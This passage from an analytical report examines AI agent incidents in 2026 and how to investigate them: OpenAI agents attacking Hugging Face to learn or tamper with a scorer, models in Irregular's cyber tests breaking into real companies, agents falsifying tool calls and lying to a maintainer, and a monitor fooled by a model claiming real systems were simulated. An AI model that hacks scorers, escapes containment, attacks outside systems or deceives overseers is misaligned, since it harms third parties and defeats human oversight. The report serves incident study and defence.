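| Five of the ten runs went wrong only because of earlier agents | 5 in 122 | 72 |
| A rare failure (illustrative) | 1 in 25,000 | About 75,000 |

The table has a row about earlier agents because the calculation assumes that runs are independent, and AISI's were not. One agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The split of five and five is invented, but any such influence means that the 122 runs contain less information than 122 independent runs would. AISI and GitHub have since removed the material the agents left on GitHub's site, so a rerun might be clean for that reason even if the fix was useless.

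The calculation also treats the original rate as exact, although that rate is estimated from only ten cases. Under Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both sets of runs, the developer would need 42 clean runs instead of 36.

Even then, the result would show only that the fix probably lowered the failure rate. If the fix only halved the rate, the developer would still see 36 clean runs about 22% of the time. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 clean runs. A developer that plans to launch tens of thousands of agents would need far more.

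### Failures too rare to rerun

For a failure that occurs once in 25,000 runs, 75,000 reruns are rarely practical. The July investigation spent roughly $300 per transcript on analysis, and at that rate, analysing all the reruns would cost over $22 million. But a developer that launches 50,000 agents should expect about two such failures, so it can't ignore them.

One solution is to divide the failure into stages. Suppose that an agent probes its environment in 5% of runs, finds a way out in 4% of those, and attacks an outside system in 2% of the runs where it finds one. The whole failure then happens in one run in 25,000. If the developer has saved the state of runs just after the agent found a way out, the developer can restart them from that point many times on a simulated network. Testing a fix for the last stage then takes only 149 clean runs.

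Testing a fix on saved runs works only if the runs are typical and the fix does not affect the earlier stages. The developer also needs some examples of agents getting out, which may be hard to find. It can produce more by making the conditions worse, such as by giving agents impossible tasks and large reasoning budgets. The resulting rate will overstate how often agents get out in ordinary use, but the developer can learn with little effort whether the fix makes much difference under these conditions.

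The developer can also test safeguards directly, without waiting for an agent to try to get past them. For example, it can program a harmless connection attempt to an outside address and check that the network blocks it. This can show that a particular route is closed, but it doesn't measure how often agents will look for another.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI attributes the attack largely to training. Its models had learned reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend, and they kept working when a task seemed hopeless. OpenAI says they looked for the solutions online. But the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say in their summary that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

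The evidence for OpenAI's account comes mainly from training and from the pattern of tasks and reasoning budgets in the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues relied on what agents wrote and did between 7 and 13 July. They recorded overlapping motives for 100 agents and also had an AI model choose a main motive for each. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

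Those 100 agents all joined during the busiest hour, so their motives may differ from those of the agents that started the attack. According to OpenAI, agents were already trying to get material about their tasks from Hugging Face on 8 July. They seem to have started searching for Hugging Face credentials the next day, when the founder of the message board wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. Those attempts might contain solutions and show how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to separate.

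The agents' conduct is better evidence than these classifications. Agents could already generate the expected answers, so an agent that was only trying to get an answer had little reason to attack anyone. It might still have been looking for a proper method of reaching the answer, to satisfy the scorer it imagined. But many agents were already confident that their task had no such method.

The two accounts are mostly compatible because they address different questions. Stealing a solution and fooling a scorer are both forms of reward hacking, and training could have encouraged either. OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to convince the evaluator that they had not cheated. The accounts disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this.

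A removal test could help show whether worry about the scorer was the agents' main motive. OpenAI could show agents the real scoring code, which accepts a correct answer however the agent got it, and run the evaluation against a simulated copy of Hugging Face. If that worry was the main motive, most of the agents' interest in the copy should disappear. If they attack it just as often, that explanation is probably wrong. OpenAI has locked away the model that did most of the work, so it would have to unlock it or begin with Sol.

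This experiment would not show where the motive came from. When the two reports came out in August, nobody had tested whether the main model would have attacked Hugging Face if training had never rewarded cheating. If those rewards were decisive, correcting them should help in every setting. But if a capable, persistent model would do much the same without them when it faces an impossible task, the developer will have to rely more on containment.

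### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

An investigator can ask the model why it acted as it did, and the answer may be useful as a suggestion. But a new run has no memory of the old one beyond any records the investigator supplies, so the model interprets the transcript much as an outsider would. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly argues that an agent's fluent explanation can't replace tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected.

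Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, but it often contains more than one motive. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues studied, 66 also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. The transcripts do not show which reason alone would have led an agent to act. Some reasons were also very vague. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers thought that other agents' logs might contain something new even if everything else failed.

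The investigator can at least check whether an agent's later actions fit its stated motive. One of the main agents coordinating the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to break into. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, which fits that motive. But its transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

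An agent's beliefs can be as hard to establish as its motives. AISI has found mixed evidence on whether its agents knew they were dealing with real people or thought everyone was part of the test. If an agent thought the maintainer it lied to was part of the test, it may need a clearer description of where the test ends. If it knew the maintainer was a real person, the problem is more serious, and a clearer description may not be enough.

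Errors can also arise when another model reads the reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives, although Sol had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had described malicious code deceptively. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. It would help to repeat the classification with another developer's model and have people check a random sample.

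### Finding the cause automatically

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can find the cause of a failure in an agent's logs. In an early benchmark, Who&When (2025), the model reads records of several agents failing at a task together and has to identify which agent was responsible and which step was the decisive error. These logs are short. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 126 of the cases, with a median length of about 2,400 tokens, whereas many of the July transcripts ran to millions.

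Raj and colleagues argue that the main difficulty with long logs is finding the relevant evidence. A model tends to settle on a plausible cause early and leave much of the log unread. They therefore asked a model for a first answer, then told it three times to challenge that answer and look for evidence it had not examined. For comparison, they asked the same model to reconsider its first answer three times without telling it to read more.

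They also built a harder benchmark, MegaRCA-Mix, from 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. People labelled the first consequential error in each run. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the three benchmarks with the longest logs. F1 penalises both wrong and missed causes. A perfect score on every measure is 1.

| Benchmark and measure | Cases | Model | First answer | Reconsidering | Searching further |
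|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, F1 | 50 | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix, F1 | 50 | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL, joint accuracy on the place and type of error | 148 | Opus 4.8 | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.152 |
| TRAIL, joint accuracy on the place and type of error | 148 | GPT-5.5 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.207 |
| TELBench, accuracy on the earliest harmful error | 33 | Opus 4.8 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 |
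| TELBench, accuracy on the earliest harmful error | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |

Searching further helped, but reconsidering helped GPT-5.5 just as much on MegaRCA-Mix. On TELBench, searching further gave each model two more correct cases out of 33, and the best result was still only eight. On Who&When and AgentRx, another benchmark with short logs, the models had already read most of the evidence. Further questions uncovered little and often led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

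These scores measure agreement with human labels, which may name the wrong cause. MegaRCA-Mix also gives each run a single first error, which suits a failed coding task better than an incident with many contributing factors, like July's. The method assigns faults to components such as the model, its scaffolding, the environment or the scorer, so it would not identify the decision to let the June evaluation continue.

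For now, automated attribution is most useful for suggesting what to test. If a model identifies one step in a long log as the cause, the investigator can repeatedly restart the run from just before that step, with and without correcting the error, and compare how often the failure occurs. If the failure is equally common either way, the model probably identified the wrong step.

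## Judging whether incidents in different organisations share a cause

When a developer finds out why its agents misbehaved, other developers will want to know whether theirs could do the same. A report can warn them of the cause, but the warning is directly useful only to companies exposed to it. Sharing reports therefore depends on the assumption that incidents in different organisations often have the same causes. This assumption has no established name, but it can be described as the "shared-cause assumption". Investigators have to judge the assumption separately for each cause, because two incidents can share one cause and differ in the rest.

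### Safeguards that fail together

A simpler version of the problem arises inside a single system. Suppose a network block and a monitor must both fail before an agent can harm an outside system, and each fails in 1% of runs. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of runs, or one in 10,000. The actual rate is higher if a single fault can disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, one faulty configuration file might open the network and switch off the monitor.

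Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that a safeguard fails, and β the proportion of its failures that come from a cause affecting both safeguards. The probability that both fail is then roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the calculation is:

- The common cause disables both safeguards with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
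- Each safeguard fails for its own reasons with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so both do so with probability 0.009² = 0.000081.
- The total is about 0.00108, or one run in 925. This is about 11 times as often as if the failures were independent.

The common cause accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures but over 90% of the joint ones. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause would therefore reduce the total only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. Halving β would reduce it to about 0.00059, so the developer would do better to make its two existing safeguards more independent of each other.

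A monitor can share a weakness with the model it watches. In a 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while maintaining that they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident because they too accepted the model's argument that the systems were simulated. The classifiers that block hacking in Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have stopped the attack.

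### How organisations come to share a cause

A fault at a shared supplier can cause incidents at two companies, much as a fault in a shared file can make two safeguards fail. Incidents in different organisations can share a cause in at least five ways.

| What they share | Example from 2026 | Who else may be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in tests run by two different organisations | Anyone running the same version with similar tools and safeguards |
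| Supplier's software | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the product behind its package service | Anyone running an affected version |
| Outside evaluator | An evaluator's test environment had an open internet connection by mistake | The evaluator's other clients |
| Training method | OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for cheating | Developers that reward results without checking how agents got them |
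| Benchmark | ExploitGym probably includes many tasks that agents cannot solve in the intended way | Anyone running it without removing those tasks |

Quick checks are worth doing even when a shared cause seems unlikely. A company can check in a few minutes which version of Artifactory it runs, but it may need weeks to find out whether its training rewards cheating.

One incident can also help to cause another, which is different from sharing a cause. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Removing the token would have prevented this reuse without changing whatever inclined either model to go outside the test.

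Similar outcomes can have different causes. ComplexDiscovery mentions that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 retrieved benchmark answers from GitHub because a list of permitted sites was too broad. Like the agents in July, it used the internet to get round a test, but patching Artifactory would not have narrowed the list.

Models from different developers may also share faults because they learn from similar data in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of over 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models with the same developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models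 had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a second developer's model will be safe where the first developer's model failed, or that one model will catch another's mistakes. They are weak evidence about incidents because they come from test questions and a job-applicant screening task, not from agents working for many hours. Some of the agreement may also come from misleading questions or errors in the answer key, which would make accurate models look more alike than they are.

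### The incidents in Irregular's tests

The best evidence on shared causes comes from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models for several developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found the first cases. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

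All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open.

The report that prompted Anthropic's review described OpenAI's agents getting out through a software flaw, which was a different cause from the one Anthropic found. The report still helped because Anthropic looked for any run in which a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been closed. Companies can learn from an incident even if they don't share its exact cause, as long as they also search for similar outcomes.

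Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Meta confirmed a similar case to Fortune (2026) in early August. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. However, ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular informed all the affected developers in late July. By the time Google confirmed its case, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

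| Developer | What its models did | After signs that the target was real | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four models broke into real systems in seven runs | One stopped, one continued, one argued that it was in a simulation; Anthropic has studied the fourth less closely | Who the victims were |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website and used credentials it found to operate it | Not stated | Which model it was, and who the victim was |
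| Meta | A model exploited a weakness in another company's service | Not stated | Who the victim was, and what the model changed |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems with a guessed password or publicly exposed credentials | Google says it stopped each time | Who the victims were, and what made it stop |

Irregular says all the developers had the same problem. The statements support this for the open connection, although nobody has published the faulty setting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each had a case in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) attributes the coincidence to a single scenario from Irregular. If Irregular gave the same scenario to several developers, their models may have attacked the same victim, but outsiders can't check this while the victims are anonymous.

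Meta and Anthropic describe the mistake differently. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", while Anthropic refers to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and says that both could have checked the connection. If the cause was a wrong setting in Irregular's systems, only Irregular's clients are at risk, but a developer could have a similar misunderstanding with any evaluator.

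Meta's explanation also leaves out Meta's own part in the test. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta detects unusual activity and how it approves tests with reduced safeguards. A mistake by Irregular would not explain a weakness in Meta's detection or approval process.

The incidents at the four developers provide fewer than four independent pieces of evidence that AI tests are badly contained. After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The cases at Meta and Google add little evidence about containment, because they involved the same evaluator and apparently the same mistake. However, each developer's models provide new evidence about what models do when they can reach real systems.

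### Why the models behaved differently

The open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why some of them kept attacking. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (alignment is the training meant to make a model act as its developer intends). In September it largely withdrew this view. It had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task and had been reckless about possible harm.

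Anthropic reached this conclusion by restarting runs from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearly stating which systems were in scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but may not have been enough for Mythos 5.

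The model that stopped was an internal research model. When Anthropic restarted its run, the model continued the attack on most attempts, so its stopping was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. Google says that Gemini's behaviour was not a sign of misalignment because it stopped in all three cases. This is encouraging, but a model that stops only half the time would stop all three times with a probability of one in eight. Restarting Gemini's runs in the same way would give much stronger evidence.

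The two companies' evidence about training doesn't point clearly to a shared cause either. OpenAI found that cheating became more frequent during one of its training runs. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. The companies measured different behaviours, so their training may still have had similar effects.

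### Stating a cause and testing it elsewhere

An investigator can test whether a cause is shared in three steps.

1. State the cause precisely enough for another company to tell whether it is present. "Weak containment" would fit almost any of these incidents. "Irregular's supposedly closed environment had an open internet connection" tells its clients exactly what to check.
2. Predict what else the cause would produce, and what should not happen where the cause is absent.
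3. Check these predictions, preferably in cases that played no part in suggesting the cause.

One broader cause that might apply to several developers is that agents attack outside systems when they can't complete their task and have no way to end it. OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the factors behind the Hugging Face incident. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. If the cause is shared, attacks should usually begin after the agent gets stuck, and they should become rarer when agents can give up.

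The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to real companies after failing to reach their fictional targets, but Mythos 5 seems to have followed what looked like a promising opening. In the UK institute's tests, some agents misbehaved even though they could have solved the task properly. All of these examples come from runs that went wrong, so to show that being stuck makes an attack more likely, an investigator would also need to know how many stuck agents behaved well.

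The second prediction calls for an experiment. Suppose a developer has had an attack of its own and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that this was the cause. It gives its agents a way to end the task, then reruns the test on a simulated network. If the cause is shared, the developer expects the change to stop the attacks with probability 0.9. If not, it puts the probability at 0.2, since agents that give up early have less time to do harm for any reason. The attacks stop. The probability that the cause is shared is now:

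(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If the attacks had continued, the probability would have fallen to about 0.05, so the test is more decisive when the fix fails than when it works.

The result is more informative when the fix is more specific. Cutting off every connection would have stopped attacks on outside systems whatever their cause, so both probabilities would be close to 1 and the developer's estimate would stay at 0.3. Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reports that Irregular has taken this step. It is a sensible precaution, but the absence of further incidents will reveal little about why the models attacked.

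A developer can also recreate another company's incident with its own models. Anthropic built tests based on its own and other companies' incidents, including parts of the attack on Hugging Face. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave on a real network.

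### Two opposite mistakes

An investigator can go wrong by treating a local fault as universal or by dismissing a general fault as local.

| | Treating a local fault as universal | Dismissing a general fault as local |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Concluding from Irregular's mistake that every evaluator's tests have open connections | Concluding that the open connection fully explains Mythos 5's conduct |
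| Likely result | Companies look for a fault they don't have, and may give up useful outside testing | The tendency remains in the model and causes harm somewhere else |
| Evidence against it | Checks of other evaluators find that their tests are closed | The model also misbehaves where internet access was deliberate, as Mythos 5 did in the UK institute's tests |

Press coverage can encourage the first mistake by merging incidents that look alike. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* appears to count the attack on Hugging Face among the incidents at Irregular. OpenAI itself ran the test involved in that attack and says the two incidents are separate. Readers who rely on the article might think a more careful evaluator would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

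Which mistake is worse depends on what the company has to decide. If a check costs a hundredth as much as the incident, it is worth making if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the incident. Anthropic's first review took about a day to find three incidents, so other clients of outside evaluators had good reason to do a similar review without waiting for proof. Retraining a model costs far more, so it calls for stronger evidence that the fault exists.

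A quick check can also give false reassurance, as Anthropic's missed incident shows. The company later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This suggests that, within Anthropic, harm on this scale occurred only in Irregular's tests. It doesn't show that the models would behave well in another test with an open connection, because perhaps few of the other runs combined such a connection with an instruction to hack.

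### What collections of incidents can show

Someone with a large collection of incidents might hope to find shared causes by counting. METR has one of the most relevant collections. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. They come from three sources:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of models' capabilities. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and chose the most interesting after a quick review.
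- 24 came from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its models and three in an OpenAI blog post.
- Two came from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the cases are reasonable evidence that agents go beyond their instructions without anyone trying to make them. But we can't tell from the collection how often this happens or which company has the biggest problem. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic, largely because it publishes detailed accounts, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

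METR's scores measure how far an agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, so they don't identify causes either. Two agents could receive the same scores even if one had learned to cheat in training and the other had misunderstood its instructions. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both exceeding the task and deceiving people. Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the scores within METR's severity tiers, even though it was the agent in seven of the cases.

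Other databases do label causes, but annotators often have to infer them from news reports. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The labels on those incidents, together with expert knowledge, help the annotator decide how the system probably worked and why it probably failed.

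When the developer has published nothing, looking at how similar incidents were labelled is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis about the cause. It is a poor way to judge whether incidents share a cause, because it partly assumes that they do. If several translation failures are already labelled "distributional bias", the annotator has a reason to label the next one the same way. Someone who later counts the labels will find a recurring cause, but some of the recurrence comes from annotators consulting one another's guesses.

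Pittaras and McGregor partly address this problem by marking each label as "known" or "potential". About 51% of the labels on their first 41 incidents were "potential". The incidents averaged 3.8 technical causes each, so two incidents had many ways to match by chance. The taxonomy also covered only technical causes at that stage, so it would have had no obvious category for a misunderstanding between a developer and its evaluator.

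Broader categories make false matches more likely. Sidhu and colleagues describe a widely used scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that sorts causes by who or what acted, whether the act was intentional and when it happened. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Irregular could easily fall into the same category, although the attack began with a software flaw and the incidents at Irregular began with an open connection. Sidhu and colleagues also report that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the whole database, so a count of causes covers only the incidents that somebody chose to label.

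Even basic facts can vary between entries on the same incident. The OECD's incident monitor publishes AI-generated summaries, and has several on Meta's breach. According to *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the incident involved changes to the other company's systems, but according to *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), there was no damage. *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the breach with an unrelated court ruling on children's mental health. Someone counting entries would record several incidents instead of one, and might link the breach to the ruling.

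The account of the changes seems to come from a single unnamed person cited by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page handles the uncertainty better, noting that Meta had not publicly confirmed which model was involved or the fuller account of what happened inside the other company. An investigator can use an entry like this to decide whom to ask, but should wait for evidence from Meta, Irregular or the victim before counting the case as another incident with the same cause.

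## Giving outside investigators access to a developer's evidence

After most AI incidents, the developer holds the evidence that would best explain what happened: the model's weights, the transcripts and the training records. Its own conduct is also in question, and outsiders can't check its explanation without seeing the same evidence. Branch (2026) complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that frontier developers largely decide what information reaches outside researchers and officials.

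### What each level of access can show

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can reach.

| Access | What the investigator has | Who typically has it | What they can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and training records, as well as logs | The developer | Whether the fault came from training, such as poisoned data or a hidden trigger | How far to trust the methods, which are often approximate for large models |
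| Grey-box | Prompts, logs, tool records and retrieved documents, but not the model's internals | A company using somebody else's model | Whether a prompt injection, a corrupted document or a faulty permission explains the behaviour | What went wrong inside the model, if none of these explains it |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | A regulator or response team that arrives later | Whether the harmful behaviour is systematic | Whether the cause lies in the model or in what it was given |

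Their example of an imaginary financial firm shows the difference. The firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be a prompt injection, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool. It might also be poisoned fine-tuning data, the extra examples a company uses to adapt a finished model to a task.

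The firm replays what it can. The document store entry doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the recorded transaction checks ran as configured. These results count against two of the explanations, and the firm reaches a finding with medium confidence. The regulator builds an imitation of the assistant from its outputs and can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether it came from the model or its inputs. The supplier has also updated the model by then, so the regulator's confidence is low. Only the supplier can link the advice to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, which it does with high confidence.

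These levels of confidence are based only on what each party could examine, so they don't account for what each party would like to find. If a customer provided the fine-tuning data, the supplier's finding shifts blame to the customer, so the regulator has good reason to ask for a check. If the supplier collected the data itself, the finding is closer to an admission. Either way, the regulator could ask the supplier to retrain the model without the suspect examples and let an outsider watch the test. The outsider would not need to take away the weights or the data.

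Many investigators have access somewhere between these levels. Wijk and colleagues had unredacted transcripts at OpenAI, including the agents' reasoning, which is better evidence than most grey-box investigators get. But they had no training data and could not run the main model.

### The terms of the investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed the terms on 29 July with three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They would answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. This was reasonable because many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible, but it also directed some attention to a test that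 other people had designed.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded:

- how training had produced the behaviour and how OpenAI could correct it
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked
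- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own research cluster

The warnings of late May also fell outside the period, so the public has mainly OpenAI's account of how the company handled them.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but the investigators accepted about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

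OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI sent comments or redactions on four occasions in August, and the investigators made corrections and some changes to emphasis and tone. However, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without letting them say so, and they stated that it had not.

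This was more freedom than METR had in some earlier work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its early access to GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, partly because it had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) made 17 recommendations on how OpenAI tested whether somebody could retrain an open model for dangerous purposes. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for that post.

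### What the extra days changed

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They began with about 80 transcripts and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 more, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

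OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. They took 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and tried to find which agent had written each one, but their transcripts included the agent responsible for only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had transcripts of roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much fuller set of transcripts, which the investigators examined on 15 and 16 August.

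The third visit changed the findings considerably. On that visit, the investigators first discovered the falsified tool calls and learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, usually meant an agent coordinating much of the work. Cotra said they understood the agents' complex organisation only on their last day, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

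Having more transcripts only partly explains why the investigators found the falsified tool calls after the first two visits. If those calls were spread evenly, about 20 of the first 285 transcripts contained one, but nobody noticed during those visits. The investigators also needed time to learn the agents' private vocabulary and work out what to search for. If they had stopped after the two planned days, they could have reported honestly on everything they had seen and still missed the falsification, one of the most important facts about the evidence.

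OpenAI deserves some credit for helping the investigators show that their data was incomplete and then supplying more, when it could have published the early draft with its caveats.

### Objections to the terms

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened. He told the New York Times that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His objection is hard to dismiss because a developer that loses control of its own research cluster may also lose control of the systems it uses to monitor and stop its agents. No outside investigator has reported on how OpenAI's infrastructure was compromised.

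Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, objected to the restrictions themselves. She said that outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies that make those systems also care about their intellectual property.

The investigators may also have had reason to avoid offending OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

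The published findings give some reason to believe the investigators. Their account of the agents' motives differs from OpenAI's, and they describe in detail how much they had to rely on AI models that made mistakes. If they were influenced by the wish for future access, it probably affected their wording and how hard they pressed for wider terms, which readers can't easily check.

Even with these limits, the investigators established facts that nobody could have learned from Hugging Face's logs. For example, they searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered warning a human about the hacking or cheating, and none that tried to. OpenAI can use this finding when it designs training or a way for agents to report problems, whatever the original cause of the attack.

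Senator Josh Hawley complained in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September that the company had "redacted many important details". It is unclear which document he meant, but his complaint may be consistent with the investigators' statement about redactions. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and the investigators marked the omission. That context may not be needed to establish what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it matters a great deal for explaining why they did it.

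### Developers' reasons for restricting access

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, but some of these justify much less secrecy than others.

Users' privacy was little reason for secrecy in July, but it would be a strong one if the transcripts contained customers' conversations. The developer could then remove names where possible and let investigators read the relevant records on its premises without taking copies away.

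Having investigators read the evidence on site also protects most trade secrets, and a confidentiality agreement can cover what they remember. The investigators at OpenAI read the agents' full reasoning, while the public saw only selected excerpts. Trade secrets can justify a less detailed public report, but they are a poor reason to stop investigators from asking a question. For example, an investigator could test whether the agents would have done worse things and publish the answer without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

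Staged disclosure works well for security concerns, because transcripts of an attack may describe flaws that a supplier has not yet fixed. Investigators see everything immediately, affected companies receive what they need to protect themselves, and the public gets the technical details after the flaws are fixed. Rerunning the main model is riskier, which justifies isolated hardware and perhaps a long delay, but not a permanent refusal.

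Legal exposure is the hardest problem to solve. A confidentiality agreement binds the investigator, but a court can still order the investigator or the developer to produce documents. Sharing a privileged document with an outsider may also forfeit the privilege. Having investigators read documents on site does not remove these risks, and staged disclosure only postpones them. A legislature could protect certain evidence given to a safety investigation, but it would have to ensure that companies could not shield existing records from victims by handing them to an investigator.

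None of these reasons explains why the investigators had only six days. OpenAI's staff were unusually busy in August and had to prepare the data, so the first visits may have had to be short. A longer visit later in the year would not have exposed any more secrets to the public.

### METR's proposal

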